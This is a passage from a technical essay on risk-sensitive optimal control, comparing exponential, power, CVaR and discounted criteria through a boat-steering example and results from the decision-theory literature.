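By the delta property, the same p must work for costs of 1, 2 and 3, for 2, 3 and 4, and so on. Each unit of cost therefore adds (1 − p)/p times as much disutility as the unit before. If p is ½, the steps are equal and D is a straight line. Otherwise the steps grow or shrink geometrically, which makes D an exponential with θ = ln((1 − p)/p). For example, p is 0.475 when θ = 0.1. Repeating the argument with steps of a half, a quarter and so on fixes D at points as close together as we like, and because D always rises, this determines all the values in between.

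Alaoui and Penta's harbour fee led to the same result, which is much older than risk-sensitive control. In *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (2009), Kupper and Schachermayer credit versions of it to Mitio Nagumo and Bruno de Finetti, who studied generalised averages around 1930.

The drawback of exponential utility is that the owner's caution can't depend on the cost already incurred. The captain who runs out of fuel at a cost of 8 has a good reason to violate the delta property. The problem is milder in gambling. Bäuerle and Rieder's *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* analyses a casino game in which a gambler chooses a stake in each of a series of independent rounds. Suppose the gambler wins each round with probability 0.6. With exponential utility and a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, the best stake is about $20, whether the gambler owns $100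 or $1 million. With square-root utility, the best stake is 38% of the gambler's wealth. Most people would find the second rule more sensible for decisions about money.

A designer who finds the delta property slightly too strong can weaken it. *Constant Exchange Risk Properties* proves that one weaker condition allows six kinds of function. Besides the linear and exponential functions, these are the quadratic, the sum of two exponentials, and the sum and the product of a linear function and an exponential.

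### Costs that come together

The delta property concerns the total cost of a run. A second argument starts with the cost of each second. The usual condition for making choices about one second without considering the others is utility independence, which means that a person's ranking of gambles over the cost of one second does not depend on a known, fixed cost in another.

For two seconds with costs c₁ and c₂, let D(c₁, c₂) be the disutility of the pair, with D(0, 0) = 0. Whatever the fixed value of c₂, D must rank gambles over c₁ in the same way, so it is a rescaled version of D(c₁, 0):

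D(c₁, c₂) = a(c₂)·D(c₁, 0) + D(0, c₂)

The same holds with the seconds exchanged, for some other multiplier b(c₁). Equating the two expressions and rearranging gives

(a(c₂) − 1)/D(0, c₂) = (b(c₁) − 1)/D(c₁, 0)

The left side depends only on c₂ and the right side only on c₁, so both must equal a constant k, and therefore

D(c₁, c₂) = D(c₁, 0) + D(0, c₂) + k·D(c₁, 0)·D(0, c₂)

If k is zero, the disutility D is additive. Otherwise, 1 + kD is a product with one factor for each second, and decision analysts call D multiplicative. LEQG control has this multiplicative form, with k = θ and a disutility of (exp(θc) − 1)/θ for each second.

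Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, gives conditions of this kind for any number of attributes and applies them to a six-attribute problem about Mexico City's airports. There are as many conditions as attributes, and each concerns only trade-offs between two attributes or gambles over one, so Keeney expects decision makers to be able to check them. That is realistic for six attributes, but for a run of 100 seconds the designer will in practice assume most of the conditions without checking them. Harvey (1986), in *Utility Functions for Infinite-Period Planning*, credits Meyer with the corresponding result for planning over many periods.

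The difference between additive and multiplicative disutility appears when costs in different seconds are related. Suppose each of two seconds costs 0 or 10 with even odds.

| How the two costs go together | Possible totals | Expected total | Certain equivalent at θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) or (0, 0) | 20 or 0 | 10 | 14.3 |
| Independent | 0, 10 or 20 | 10 | 12.4 |
| (10, 0) or (0, 10) | always 10 | 10 | 10 |

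An additive disutility scores each second by itself, so it gives the rows the same score. The exponential with positive θ penalises bad seconds more when they come together, which Harvey calls aversion to "catastrophe". Harvey reports that in 1975 Scott Richard, whose coin-toss test Aumann adopts, assumed both this aversion and utility independence, which left only the risk-averse multiplicative form.

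In *Additive von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions* (1967), Robert Pollak had already identified the assumption that separates the two forms. He considers choices between two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes that are whole sequences. His weak condition applies when one period has the same value in all four sequences. It requires that this shared value never affect the choice, which allows both the additive and the multiplicative form. His strong condition extends the requirement to gambles that share the value only in their first sequences, and it allows only the additive form.

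The table's example compares an even chance of (10, x) or (0, 0) with an even chance of (0, x) or (10, 0). When x is 0, the two gambles are identical, so anyone is indifferent between them. The strong condition then requires indifference at x = 10 too, where the first gamble costs 20 or 0 and the second always costs 10. An owner who prefers either gamble at x = 10 has to reject the strong condition but can keep the weak one.

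Costs in control problems are usually correlated over time, because a boat that is off the line now will probably still be off it a second later. In the endless boat problem, the LQG gain of 0.618 leaves a correlation of 0.146 between the costs of successive seconds. The gain of 0.884, optimal at θW = 0.4, reduces it to 0.013. The higher gain therefore shortens long periods of high cost as well as making offsets smaller.

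Utility independence also has drawbacks. A crew that gets seasick may find a rough minute much worse right after another, even when both are certain. Harvey notes that models of this kind exclude such links between periods and also leave out the anxiety of waiting a long time for uncertainty to end.

The independence condition leads to the exponential of a sum, but that sum need not be the quadratic cost, because the factors in the product can be any increasing functions of the stage costs. The sum is the quadratic cost only if the owner also ranks runs with certain outcomes by C.

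### Keeping a running total

A designer with an exponential disutility can ignore the cost so far. Bäuerle and Rieder show what replaces this convenience for other functions. Let Vₙ(x, y) be the lowest expected disutility with n steps left, when the state is x and the cost so far is y. Then V₀(x, y) = D(y), and

Vₙ(x, y) = minimum over u of E[Vₙ₋₁(x', y + cost of this step)]

where x' is the next state. Bäuerle and Rieder prove, for positive and bounded stage costs, that an optimal rule exists and needs to know only x and y.

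In the one-step boat problem, the best correction depends on y, the cost so far. With a starting offset of 2 metres, W = 1 and squared disutility, the best correction is 1.12 metres when y = 0, 1.06 metres when y = 5, and 1.01 metres when y = 50, which is almost the LQG correction of 1 metre. For a longer run, the designer would have to tabulate the thrust for every combination of distance, speed and cost so far. With 100 values of each, including the cost increases the table from 10,000 entries to a million, and no Riccati recursion can replace it.

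Cheu and Kreinovich turn the convenience into a theorem. Suppose the designer wants to calculate the expected disutility of two independent costs added together from their two separate expected disutilities. With squared disutility this fails, because

E[(X + Y)²] = E[X²] + E[Y²] + 2·E[X]·E[Y]

and the last term requires the means as well. They prove that only linear and exponential functions need no such extra information. The link with the delta property is direct, since a sure cost is independent of everything, and letting Y be sure gives the driver's extra minute again.

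Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give tractability as the main reason the exponential dominates risk-sensitive dynamic decision making. Tractability is a good reason for an engineer to try the exponential first, but it isn't evidence about what the boat's owner wants. However, Bäuerle and Rieder find that problems with power functions are about as complex as exponential ones. In the casino game, for instance, the gambler's capital is both the state and the running total, so the state needs no extra variable to track the total.

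### Several values of θ at once

All these arguments assume that the owner minimises an expected disutility. Without that assumption, the delta property allows many other scores, and a stronger condition is needed to narrow them down. One candidate is additivity, which requires the certain equivalent of the sum of two independent costs to equal the sum of their certain equivalents. An owner who accepts it can judge each independent venture by itself and ignore unrelated background risks.

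Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, find every score that has this property. They also require that the score depend only on the distribution of the cost, never fall when costs rise, and give a sure cost its own value. Every such score is a weighted average of exponential certain equivalents,

Σ μᵢ · (1/θᵢ) log E[exp(θᵢC)]

or the corresponding integral, where the weights μᵢ add up to one. The values θᵢ can lie anywhere from minus infinity, where the certain equivalent is the lowest possible cost, to plus infinity, where it is the highest.

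The proof depends on the surprising fact that if a cost X has a higher exponential certain equivalent than a cost Y at every θ, there is an independent cost Z such that X + Z is at least as likely as Y + Z to exceed any given level. A score that never falls when costs rise must then be at least as high for X + Z as for Y + Z. By additivity, the score of Z cancels, so the score of X is at least as high as that of Y. The score therefore depends only on the exponential certain equivalents, and by a standard theorem of analysis, it is a weighted average of them.

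Additivity alone thus doesn't restrict the score to a single θ. For Gaussian costs, every such score equals the mean plus half the average θ times the variance, so a designer who gives equal weight to θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9 ranks these costs exactly like one who uses θ = 0.5. For the cost ½x² with x standard normal, however, the first designer's score is 0.903 and the second's is 0.693.

An average can also mix risk aversion with risk seeking. Give equal weight to θ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1, and consider a 1% chance of a cost of 50. The score is 4.58, so the owner would accept a sure cost nine times the expected cost to avoid the risk. If the owner instead faces a cost of 50 with a 1% chance of escaping it, the score is 45.42, so the owner prefers this gamble to a sure cost of 46, even though its expected cost is 49.5. Mu and colleagues have in mind people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

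This example belongs to a small family that Mu and colleagues single out with a condition called betweenness. It requires someone who is indifferent between two gambles to be just as satisfied with a coin flip that decides which one they get. For costs, the family gives a weight of β to θ = aβ and a weight of 1 − β to θ = −a(1 − β), where β lies between 0 and 1. Full expected utility leaves only one θ, so a designer who wants additivity and a single θ has to assume expected utility as well, or another condition that rules out mixtures of θ.

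The theorem covers bounded costs, and a second version covers unbounded costs whose exponential certain equivalent is finite at every θ. Neither version covers a squared Gaussian cost, because its certain equivalent becomes infinite when θ is large. Mu and colleagues cite an earlier result by three of them, which shows that the mean is the only additive score that is finite for every cost with finite moments. A designer who required that much generality would therefore have to return to LQG control.

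### Agreeing with tomorrow's judgement

Kupper and Schachermayer reach a single θ without assuming expected utility. Their main assumption is time consistency. The designer will rescore the gamble tomorrow, when more is known, and today's score of the gamble must equal today's score of that future score. They also assume that the score has the delta property, depends only on the distribution of the final cost, and is positive for any extra cost that has a positive probability. They prove that the score must then be the exponential certain equivalent for some θ, where θ = 0 gives the mean and an infinite θ gives the worst case.

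Their proof builds bounded gambles out of tiny coin tosses. It starts with a toss that raises or lowers the cost by a small ε, and adds the sure adjustment that brings the toss's score to zero. For some θ, the exponential score of the adjusted toss is also zero. If a cost changes through a long series of these adjusted tosses, time consistency implies that its score stays at the starting value, whatever rule decides when the series stops. Well-chosen stopping rules can approximate any bounded gamble as closely as desired, so the score of the tiny toss determines the scores of all the others.

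Without the delta property, Kupper and Schachermayer need slightly stronger technical conditions and obtain the certain equivalent of some increasing utility function, which can have any shape. Time consistency therefore leads to expected utility, and the delta property makes the utility function exponential.

Averaging the scores for several values of θ fails the test. Suppose a designer gives equal weight to the scores for θ = 0 and θ = 0.2, and the cost is 10 if two fair coins both land tails (probability ¼) and 0 otherwise. Scored as a whole, this gamble gets 3.64. But if the first coin lands tails, the designer will consider the second toss equivalent to a sure cost of 6.08, and an even gamble between 0 and 6.08 scores only 3.48. The designer would therefore prefer a sure cost of 3.55 to the gamble when scoring it as a whole, but would prefer the gamble when scoring it in stages.

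The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about distributions. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, point out that this assumption requires the designer to give two gambles the same score if their final costs have the same distribution, even when one is settled tomorrow and the other stays uncertain until the end of the run. A crew that hates waiting to learn the outcome would score the second gamble worse.

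Beiglböck and colleagues replace Kupper and Schachermayer's assumption with a weaker one, under which the score may also depend on how information arrives. Time consistency then allows a very wide range of scores, because the designer can work backwards from the end and apply at each step almost any rule that depends only on the distribution of the next step's score. They also show that the original assumption forces an exponential even with two periods, so the restriction doesn't arise only over long horizons.

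For a control cost, the stronger assumption seems reasonable to me only when the cost is a total that someone pays at the end, such as a fuel bill.

### A power of the cost

If the owner rejects the delta property, the obvious alternative is a power of the cost, D(c) = cᵖ with p above 1. Its Arrow–Pratt coefficient is (p − 1)/c, so absolute risk aversion falls as the cost rises. *Risk-Sensitive Control with HARA Utility* (Lim and Zhou, 2001) proposes power functions for control, under the name hyperbolic absolute risk aversion (HARA). Lim and Zhou worry that exponential controllers concentrate on the largest costs and may perform poorly in ordinary conditions.

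A power function handles large stakes much better. For an even chance of eliminating a sure cost of 100, an owner with squared disutility would risk paying 41.4 more, while the owner with θ = 0.241 would risk only 2.88 more. In the boat problems, a power function also gives any linear rule a finite score over a finite run, because every power of a squared Gaussian has a finite mean.

The power disutility Cᵖ equals exp(p·ln C), so it is an exponential applied to the logarithm of the cost. In the game, the opponent who distorts the probabilities therefore tries to raise the average of ln C, and gains little from making a very high cost higher. Lim and Zhou derive a different game with a logarithmic term, and argue that the term makes the opponent less aggressive.

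Lim and Zhou prove that the power controller can have a tighter guarantee on average cost than the exponential controller, but they leave open whether its average cost is lower. Both the power score, (E[Cᵖ])^(1/p), and the exponential certain equivalent are upper bounds on the average cost. If every possible cost exceeds (p − 1)/θ, the exponential is the more risk-averse of the two, and the lowest power score is no higher than the lowest exponential certain equivalent. Their general results assume bounded costs, which excludes the quadratic cost except in a special case they solve separately.

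In that case the state x is a single number, only its final value carries a cost, and thrust itself creates noise. Over a short time, if x drifts at rate b and receives noise of variance s per unit of time, the expected value of x to the power 2p changes at the rate

2p · |x|²ᵖ⁻² · (xb + ½(2p − 1)s)

Raising the quadratic cost to a power p > 1 has the same effect on the controller as multiplying the noise variance by 2p − 1, where p = 1 is the ordinary quadratic problem. With squared disutility (p = 2), the best controller is therefore the LQG controller for three times the noise variance. If the noise comes only from thrust, the best gain falls to a third, because steering is the source of the risk. Lim and Zhou add that this problem seems to have no closed-form solution with exponential utility, a rare case in which the exponential is harder to work with than a power.

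In most other problems, the power function lacks the exponential's convenient features, because the thrust depends on the cost so far and on costs that are certain. When costs can be zero or negative, Lim and Zhou suggest adding a constant large enough to make them positive. This doesn't affect the decisions of someone who minimises the mean, but with a power function the constant changes the preferences and so becomes a second, hidden setting for risk aversion. For example, adding 100 to every cost lowers the risk-aversion coefficient for c² at a cost of 5 from 0.2 to less than 0.01.

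Caution also decreases over a long run. The LQG boat accumulates a cost of about 81 over 100 seconds, and at that cost the coefficient for c² is 0.012. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that, under conditions including bounded costs, the lowest average cost over an infinite run equals the risk-neutral one for every p ≥ 1.

### The mean of the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction q of outcomes. *Risk-Aware Control of Systems with Quasi-Cone-Bounded Nonlinearities* (Patel and Chapman, 2026) recommends it as a way to move between the ordinary average, at q = 1, and the worst case, as q approaches 0. An owner can choose q without knowing Arrow and Pratt's work on risk aversion, because "the average of the worst 5% of runs" is much easier to understand than θ = 0.241.

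Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz present CVaR and the exponential certain equivalent as two cases of one formula. The designer sets aside a sure amount η for the cost, pays a penalty ℓ on the difference, and chooses the η that gives the lowest total:

minimum over η of { η + E[ℓ(C − η)] }

If ℓ(z) = (exp(θz) − 1)/θ, the result is the exponential certain equivalent. If ℓ(z) is z/q for positive z and zero otherwise, the result is CVaR. CVaR also has the delta property, since adding a sure cost raises η by the same amount. The delta property singles out the exponential only among expected disutilities, and CVaR isn't one because its threshold η depends on the gamble.

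CVaR avoids several of the exponential's difficulties. Doubling Q and R doubles every controller's CVaR and leaves the best controller unchanged, so the designer can choose q without regard to the units of cost. CVaR is also finite whenever the mean cost is, even for the heavier-tailed noise that the exponential criterion excludes. For the squared Gaussian ½x², the worst 5% of outcomes average 2.79.

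CVaR also allows an owner to refuse one gamble but accept a hundred like it, as in Rabin's example. An owner who judges a gamble by its average cost over the worst half of outcomes refuses a single even chance of lowering the cost by 4 or raising it by 2, because the worst half is a rise of 2. The same owner accepts a hundred independent gambles of this kind together, because the worst half of the totals averages a saving of about 76. CVaR allows this because, unlike the exponential, it isn't additive over independent risks. This seems to me the best argument against insisting on additivity.

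But CVaR responds to only one tail of the distribution, as Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Aware LQR with Temporally Coupled States*. With q = 0.05, a controller that wastes fuel on calm days can score as well as one that doesn't, as long as the calm days stay outside the worst 5%. The exponential criterion, when finite, always penalizes the waste.

The best controller is also no longer linear. The table shows the share of the starting offset that the best correction cancels in the one-step problem, with W = 1 and no earlier cost.

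| Starting offset | Exponential, θ = 0.8 | CVaR, worst 5% | Squared disutility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 83% | 83% | 56% |
| 5 metres | 83% | 71% | 51% |
| 10 metres | 83% | 60% | 50% |

At 2 metres, the CVaR designer, who averages the worst 5% of outcomes, is as cautious as an exponential designer with θ = 0.8, not far below the breakdown value of 1. At larger distances, the share that the CVaR designer cancels falls back towards the LQG value of 50%, while the exponential designer cancels the same share at every distance.

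CVaR's most serious defect for control is that it isn't time-consistent, as Kupper and Schachermayer note. Suppose the owner judges a plan by its average cost over the worst half of outcomes. A coin toss decides whether the run costs nothing or the owner must choose between a sure cost of 8 and an even gamble between 0 and 10. Before the toss, planning to gamble gives a cost of 10 with probability ¼, so the worst half averages 5. Planning to take the sure cost gives 8, so the owner plans to gamble. After an unlucky toss, the worst half of the gamble averages 10 and the sure cost is still 8, so the owner abandons the plan and takes the sure cost.

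One remedy is to apply CVaR at every step to the next step's score. Beiglböck and colleagues' weaker assumption allows this kind of score. The owner then takes the sure cost and never has to reverse a plan. But q no longer has a simple meaning. Taking the worst 5% at each of three steps can mean concentrating on one run in 8,000, and Wei and colleagues warn that such nested scores are hard to interpret.

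The other remedy is to choose the plan at the start and stick to it. For any fixed η, CVaR is an ordinary expected disutility, so the designer can find the best plan for each η by tracking the cost so far, then search for the best η. This keeps the meaning of q but requires the extra state variable. Wei and colleagues note that such problems generally have no analytical solution, and Patel and Chapman warn that the calculation can become intractable when there are many states.

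## How should long and discounted futures be treated?

A boat that never stops has no final total cost, but its controller can be judged by the average cost over time or by the discounted cost. Discounting counts a cost t steps ahead at βᵗ times its size, where the discount factor β is a little below 1. A designer who minimises expected cost can discount and still use the same rule at every step. This is no longer true with an exponential disutility, and designers have to choose between two discounted criteria that lead to different controllers.

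### The average over an endless run

The certain equivalent per step, which served earlier to compare gains for the endless boat, is the limit of

(1/(θn)) log E[exp(θCₙ)]

as n grows, where Cₙ is the total cost of the first n steps. It measures a growth rate. If each extra step eventually multiplies the expected exponential cost by λ, the limit is (ln λ)/θ. The best rule comes from the equation

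ξ + h(x) = minimum over u of { c(x, u) + (1/θ) log E[exp(θh(x'))] }

where c(x, u) is the cost of one step, ξ is the score per step, and h(x) measures how much worse it is to start in state x. For the endless boat with θ = 0.4 and W = 1, h(x) is ½ × 1.884x² and ξ is 1.752.

Risk aversion persists after this averaging only because the disutility is exponential. Suppose each step costs 0 or 10, depending on a fair coin flip. The table shows the certain equivalent of the total cost divided by the number of steps.

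| Steps | Squared disutility | Exponential, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.07 | 6.20 |
| 10 | 5.24 | 6.20 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 6.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 6.20 |

With squared disutility, doubling every cost doubles the certain equivalent, so dividing the certain equivalent of the total by n gives that of the average, Cₙ/n. In a long run that average is almost certain to be close to 5, so almost no risk remains. This is why Bäuerle and Rieder found that, for powers of 1 or more, the lowest long-run average is the same as in the risk-neutral case. Their proof requires bounded costs and a system that keeps returning to the same states under every fixed rule. They leave the risk-seeking powers below 1 as an open problem. They also note that the argument covers any score that is continuous and doubles when costs double.

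The exponential designer still cares about runs in which the average is far from 5. The runs that matter most are those in which 73% of the steps cost 10, matching the probability the imaginary opponent chose for this gamble. Each extra step makes such a run rarer by a factor of exp(0.111) but multiplies its disutility by exp(0.731). The exponents differ by 0.620, and dividing by θ gives 6.20.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz warn that the lowest average may depend on where the system starts if it can leave some states for good. Suppose a stuck valve costs 1 a second and has an even chance each second of freeing itself permanently. In practice it always comes free, so the long-run average cost is zero. But the chance that it stays stuck for n seconds is 1/2ⁿ, while at θ = 1 the disutility grows like eⁿ. The rare runs in which it stays stuck therefore determine the score, which is 1 − ln 2, or 0.307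 a second, if the valve starts stuck, and zero if it starts free. Below θ = 0.693 the score is zero in both cases. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that proofs of the equation for ξ usually require θ to be small, either explicitly or through another condition.

### Discounting the total

The direct discounted criterion applies the exponential once, to the discounted total:

(1/θ) log E[exp(θ(c₀ + βc₁ + β²c₂ + …))]

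When the designer reaches step t, the earlier costs contribute only a known factor. The remaining factor is

exp(θβᵗ(cₜ + βcₜ₊₁ + β²cₜ₊₂ + …))

which is what a designer starting afresh at step t would face with a risk sensitivity of θβᵗ. Discounting shrinks the stakes, and an exponential designer is nearly risk-neutral about small stakes. The lowest score J therefore depends on the current sensitivity as well as the state:

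J(x, θ) = minimum over u of { c(x, u) + (1/θ) log E[exp(θβJ(x', βθ))] }

The table follows the endless boat with W = 1, β = 0.9 and an initial θ of 0.4.

| Step | Effective θ | Best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.818 |
| 5 | 0.236 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.651 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.609 |
| limit | 0 | 0.588 |

The gain falls towards 0.588, the discounted LQG gain, even though the boat, the water and the prices never change. *Exponential linear quadratic optimal control with discounting* (Hopkins, 1994) derives the time-varying Riccati equations for this problem and presents it as an unusual infinite-horizon problem with constant coefficients whose optimal control varies over time. *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Hansen and Sargent, 2014, a reprint of their 1995 paper) describes the effects of risk aversion as wearing off.

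Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) had already shown that the best policy under this criterion can change from step to step. In Jaquette's example, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through with β = ½ and θ = 1, a decision maker chooses between two gambles every second period. At the time of the choice, the riskier gamble is worth 0 or 4 with equal odds, for a mean of 2. The safer one is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, for a mean of 1.4. The safer gamble is better only while the effective θ exceeds 0.456. The effective θ is 1 at the first choice and ¼ at the second, so the best policy is to choose the safer gamble once and the riskier one every time after that.

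Jaquette also proved that if the system has finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy eventually settles on a fixed rule. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, report that they could not reconstruct parts of the original proof and that one of its inequalities is false as stated. Their new proof starts from the fact that a finite system has only finitely many fixed rules. The difference between the scores of any two is an analytic function of θ, which can't change sign infinitely often near zero, so a single rule is the best fixed rule for every θ in some interval next to zero. They then show that no policy that varies over time does better when θ is small enough. Since θβᵗ shrinks towards zero, it becomes small enough for that rule to be optimal after finitely many steps.

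The theorem does not cover the boat, which has infinitely many possible positions. The boat's gain approaches 0.588 but never reaches it.

Such a plan remains optimal only if the designer keeps discounting to the original starting date. The plan's gain at step 10 is 0.651, but a designer who restarted the problem then would choose 0.818 again.

The drift towards risk neutrality can also look reckless. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, restated here in terms of costs. At each step, a boat can take a shortcut that saves 1 but has a 1% chance of wrecking it, after which every step costs 10 forever. With β = 0.9, a wreck costs 100 in discounted terms, and a risk-neutral owner takes the shortcut. Under the direct criterion with θ = 0.1, the best plan is to avoid the shortcut for 37 steps and then take it every time. The shortcut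 is just as dangerous by then, but the plan changes because, at the start, a cost 37 steps ahead counts for only 2% of its size.

### Discounting one step at a time

The recursive criterion keeps θ fixed. It defines the cost-to-go by

V(x) = minimum over u of { c(x, u) + (β/θ) log E[exp(θV(x'))] }

The designer finds the certain equivalent of the next step's cost-to-go, then discounts it. The same function V appears on both sides of the resulting equation, so the same rule is best at every step. In the shortcut example with θ = 0.1, taking the shortcut once scores 47.6 and always staying on the safe route scores zero, so the owner never takes the shortcut. In the boat example with an infinite horizon, θ = 0.4 and β = 0.9 give a constant gain of 0.870.

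Thoppe and colleagues trace this approach to Porteus, who in 1975 required preferences to be consistent from one stage to the next. Hansen and Sargent brought it into linear-quadratic control in 1995, and economists have used it widely since. In their later paper on certainty equivalence, Hansen and Sargent describe it as a version of Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin's recursive preferences. Their robust interpretation, in which the decision maker doubts the model, also applies. In *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) replace the exponential certainty equivalent with other measures of risk and again obtain a decision rule that stays the same over time for infinite-horizon problems.

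The recursive criterion gives a constant rule, but V is no longer the certain equivalent of any total cost. When β is 1, the recursive and direct criteria agree over a finite run, because the current step's cost is known and can be moved in or out of the logarithm. When β is below 1, they give different scores.

The two criteria also have different limits as the designer becomes more patient, that is, as β approaches 1. For the coin that sets each step's cost at 0 or 10, with θ = 0.1, multiplying the discounted score by 1 − β gives a cost per step. This tends to 6.20, the undiscounted average, under the recursive criterion and to 5.61 under the direct one. The direct limit is lower because the effective θ still falls from 0.1 to zero, only more slowly, so the limit is the average of the coin's certain equivalents at every θ between 0 and 0.1. The recursive criterion is therefore the better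 discounted substitute for the long-run average.

### When the coin lands

Under the recursive criterion, a designer cares when news arrives, even if nobody can act on it. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the boat incurs a cost of 10 two steps from now. The toss may happen during the first step or the second. Let β = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, with no other costs or decisions.

| Toss | Expected discounted cost | Direct score | Recursive score |
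|---|---|---|---|
| During the first step | 4.05 | 4.85 | 4.93 |
| During the second step | 4.05 | 4.85 | 5.02 |

The direct criterion depends only on the discounted total, which is 0 or 8.1 with equal odds in both rows. The recursive criterion also depends on when the toss happens. If the toss comes late, the designer computes the certain equivalent of a gamble between 0 and 10, which is 6.20, and discounts it twice. If the toss comes early, the designer knows after one step whether the cost is coming. A known cost of 10 one step ahead counts as 9, so the gamble is between 0 and 9, and its certain equivalent is discounted only once more.

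For any gamble X, the certain equivalent of βX at sensitivity θ is β times the certain equivalent of X at sensitivity βθ. Discounting before the risk adjustment therefore lowers the effective θ, while discounting afterwards leaves it unchanged. A risk-averse designer prefers to learn the outcome early, and in this example would accept up to 0.09 in added cost to do so. For θ = −0.1, the early toss scores 3.17 and the late one 3.08, so a risk-seeking designer prefers the late one.

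The score therefore violates Kupper and Schachermayer's assumption that it depends only on the distribution of the final cost. This is hard to defend for a fuel bill, because the owner would be paying for information that changes neither the bill nor what the boat does. The preference for this information comes from where β appears in the formula rather than from anything the owner expressed.

### Discounting with a hidden state

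Hansen and Sargent's recursion places the cost of the current step outside the expectation. If the designer can't observe the state, that cost is itself uncertain, and the formula no longer makes sense as it stands. Vitale moves both the current cost and the discount factor inside the exponential:

V = minimum over u of (1/θ) log E[exp(θ(c + βV'))]

When the state is observed, c is known and can be taken outside the expectation. The criterion is then Hansen and Sargent's with βθ in place of θ. In the infinite-horizon boat example, a θ of 0.4 in Vitale's formula corresponds to 0.36 in Hansen and Sargent's and gives a constant gain of 0.828.

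When the state is hidden, the expectation also covers the designer's uncertainty about the current cost. Vitale shows that Whittle's method still works if (βΠ)⁻¹ replaces Π⁻¹ in the Riccati recursion. Because the criterion leaves out past costs, the designer can keep the ordinary Kalman filter but has to accept the resulting time inconsistency.

Vitale applies the method to a central bank that uses the interest rate to keep inflation and output near their targets. A risk-averse bank reacts more strongly than a risk-neutral one. Inflation is then less variable, but the long-run variances of output and the interest rate stay the same. Vitale finds the same pattern when the bank sees the economy only after a delay.

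### A bound between the two

In the coin example, the direct score of 4.85 was lower than both recursive scores. Thoppe and colleagues prove that the recursive value is always at least as high as the direct one for any fixed stationary rule, provided that θ is positive and the system has finitely many states and actions.

Their proof, restated for costs, needs one inequality. Let λ = θ/β, and let Z be the exponential of λ times all costs from the next step onward, discounted to that step. The direct criterion at sensitivity λ involves

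E[exp(λ × total)] = exp(λc)·E[Zᵝ]

Because β is below 1, the function zᵝ is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of Zᵝ given the next state is at most the βth power of the average of Z given that state. Replacing the first quantity with the second at every step turns the direct criterion into the recursive one, so the direct score at sensitivity θ/β is at most the recursive score at θ. The direct score at θ is lower still, since certain equivalents rise with sensitivity.

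Computing the best direct policy requires the best values at θ, βθ, β²θ and so on without end. The recursive criterion requires only one set of values, and Thoppe and colleagues give two algorithms that learn it from observed transitions without a model of the system. The resulting policy has the lowest upper bound on its direct score of any stationary policy.

But the rule with the lowest bound need not have the lowest direct score, even among stationary rules. In their counterexample, a decision maker with θ/β = 1 chooses every second period between two gambles over rewards. The bolder gamble gives an even chance of 4 or nothing in the next period. The safer one gives ½ at once plus a one-in-four chance of 4. When β is close to 1, the bolder gamble is worth about 0.68 per choice under the recursive criterion and the safer one about 0.78, so the decision maker always chooses the safer one.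 Under the direct criterion, which averages over all the lower sensitivities, the bolder gamble is worth about 1.20 and the safer one about 1.04, so always choosing the bolder one is better. Greater patience makes the mismatch worse because the difference of 0.17 per choice adds up over more choices.

### Matching the criterion to the purpose

The direct criterion suits a decision maker whose costs combine into one present value. Suppose a firm sets aside money today, at a fixed rate of interest, to pay all of a ship's future repair bills. A bill due in thirty years requires only a small deposit now, so uncertainty about it puts little of today's money at risk, and it makes sense for the firm to be nearly risk-neutral about it. The firm also has a reason to keep the original starting date, because that is when it funded the reserve. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cite applications of this criterion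 to stock control and airline bookings.

An autopilot has no such date. Its designer discounts mainly to keep an endless sum finite, and would struggle to justify steering less carefully each day. The undiscounted average suits this case if θ is below the critical value and the starting state doesn't matter. Otherwise the recursive criterion gives a constant rule, although discounting does not necessarily prevent breakdown. For the boat problem with no end date, W = 1 and β = 0.9, the recursive criterion breaks down at θ = 0.5, the same value as the undiscounted one. The direct criterion breaks down at about θ = 0.575.

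A designer who adopts the recursive criterion has to measure θ with gambles whose outcome the owner learns and pays for at the next step. If the owner learns the outcome k steps before paying, the designer measures θβᵏ instead, which is about a third of θ when β = 0.9 and k = 10.

Economists like the recursive criterion for a related reason, since it lets them describe a household whose attitude to risk doesn't fade over time. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report a result by Antoine Bommier and François Le Grand that, with these preferences, greater risk aversion always means more saving. This can fail under other recursive preferences. The linear-quadratic version has an exact solution, so it is a convenient test for numerical methods. *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility* (Peng and Guo, 2026) uses it to check neural networks that learn the certain equivalent directly.

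The choice of criterion matters much less for tasks that are sure to end. Thoppe and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative and every stationary rule eventually brings a finite system to a permanent stop, the optimal values under the two criteria differ by at most a constant times 1 − β as β approaches 1.

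## Do people control movement in this way?

Many of the tasks that neuroscientists use to study movement last a second or less, so discounting hardly matters in them. A leading model of these tasks treats a person as an LQG controller whose cost combines error and effort. Braun and colleagues credit it with explaining, among other things, how arm movements vary and how two hands coordinate. But the experiments supporting it did not systematically vary the noise, so they could not show whether people also care about how widely the cost varies.

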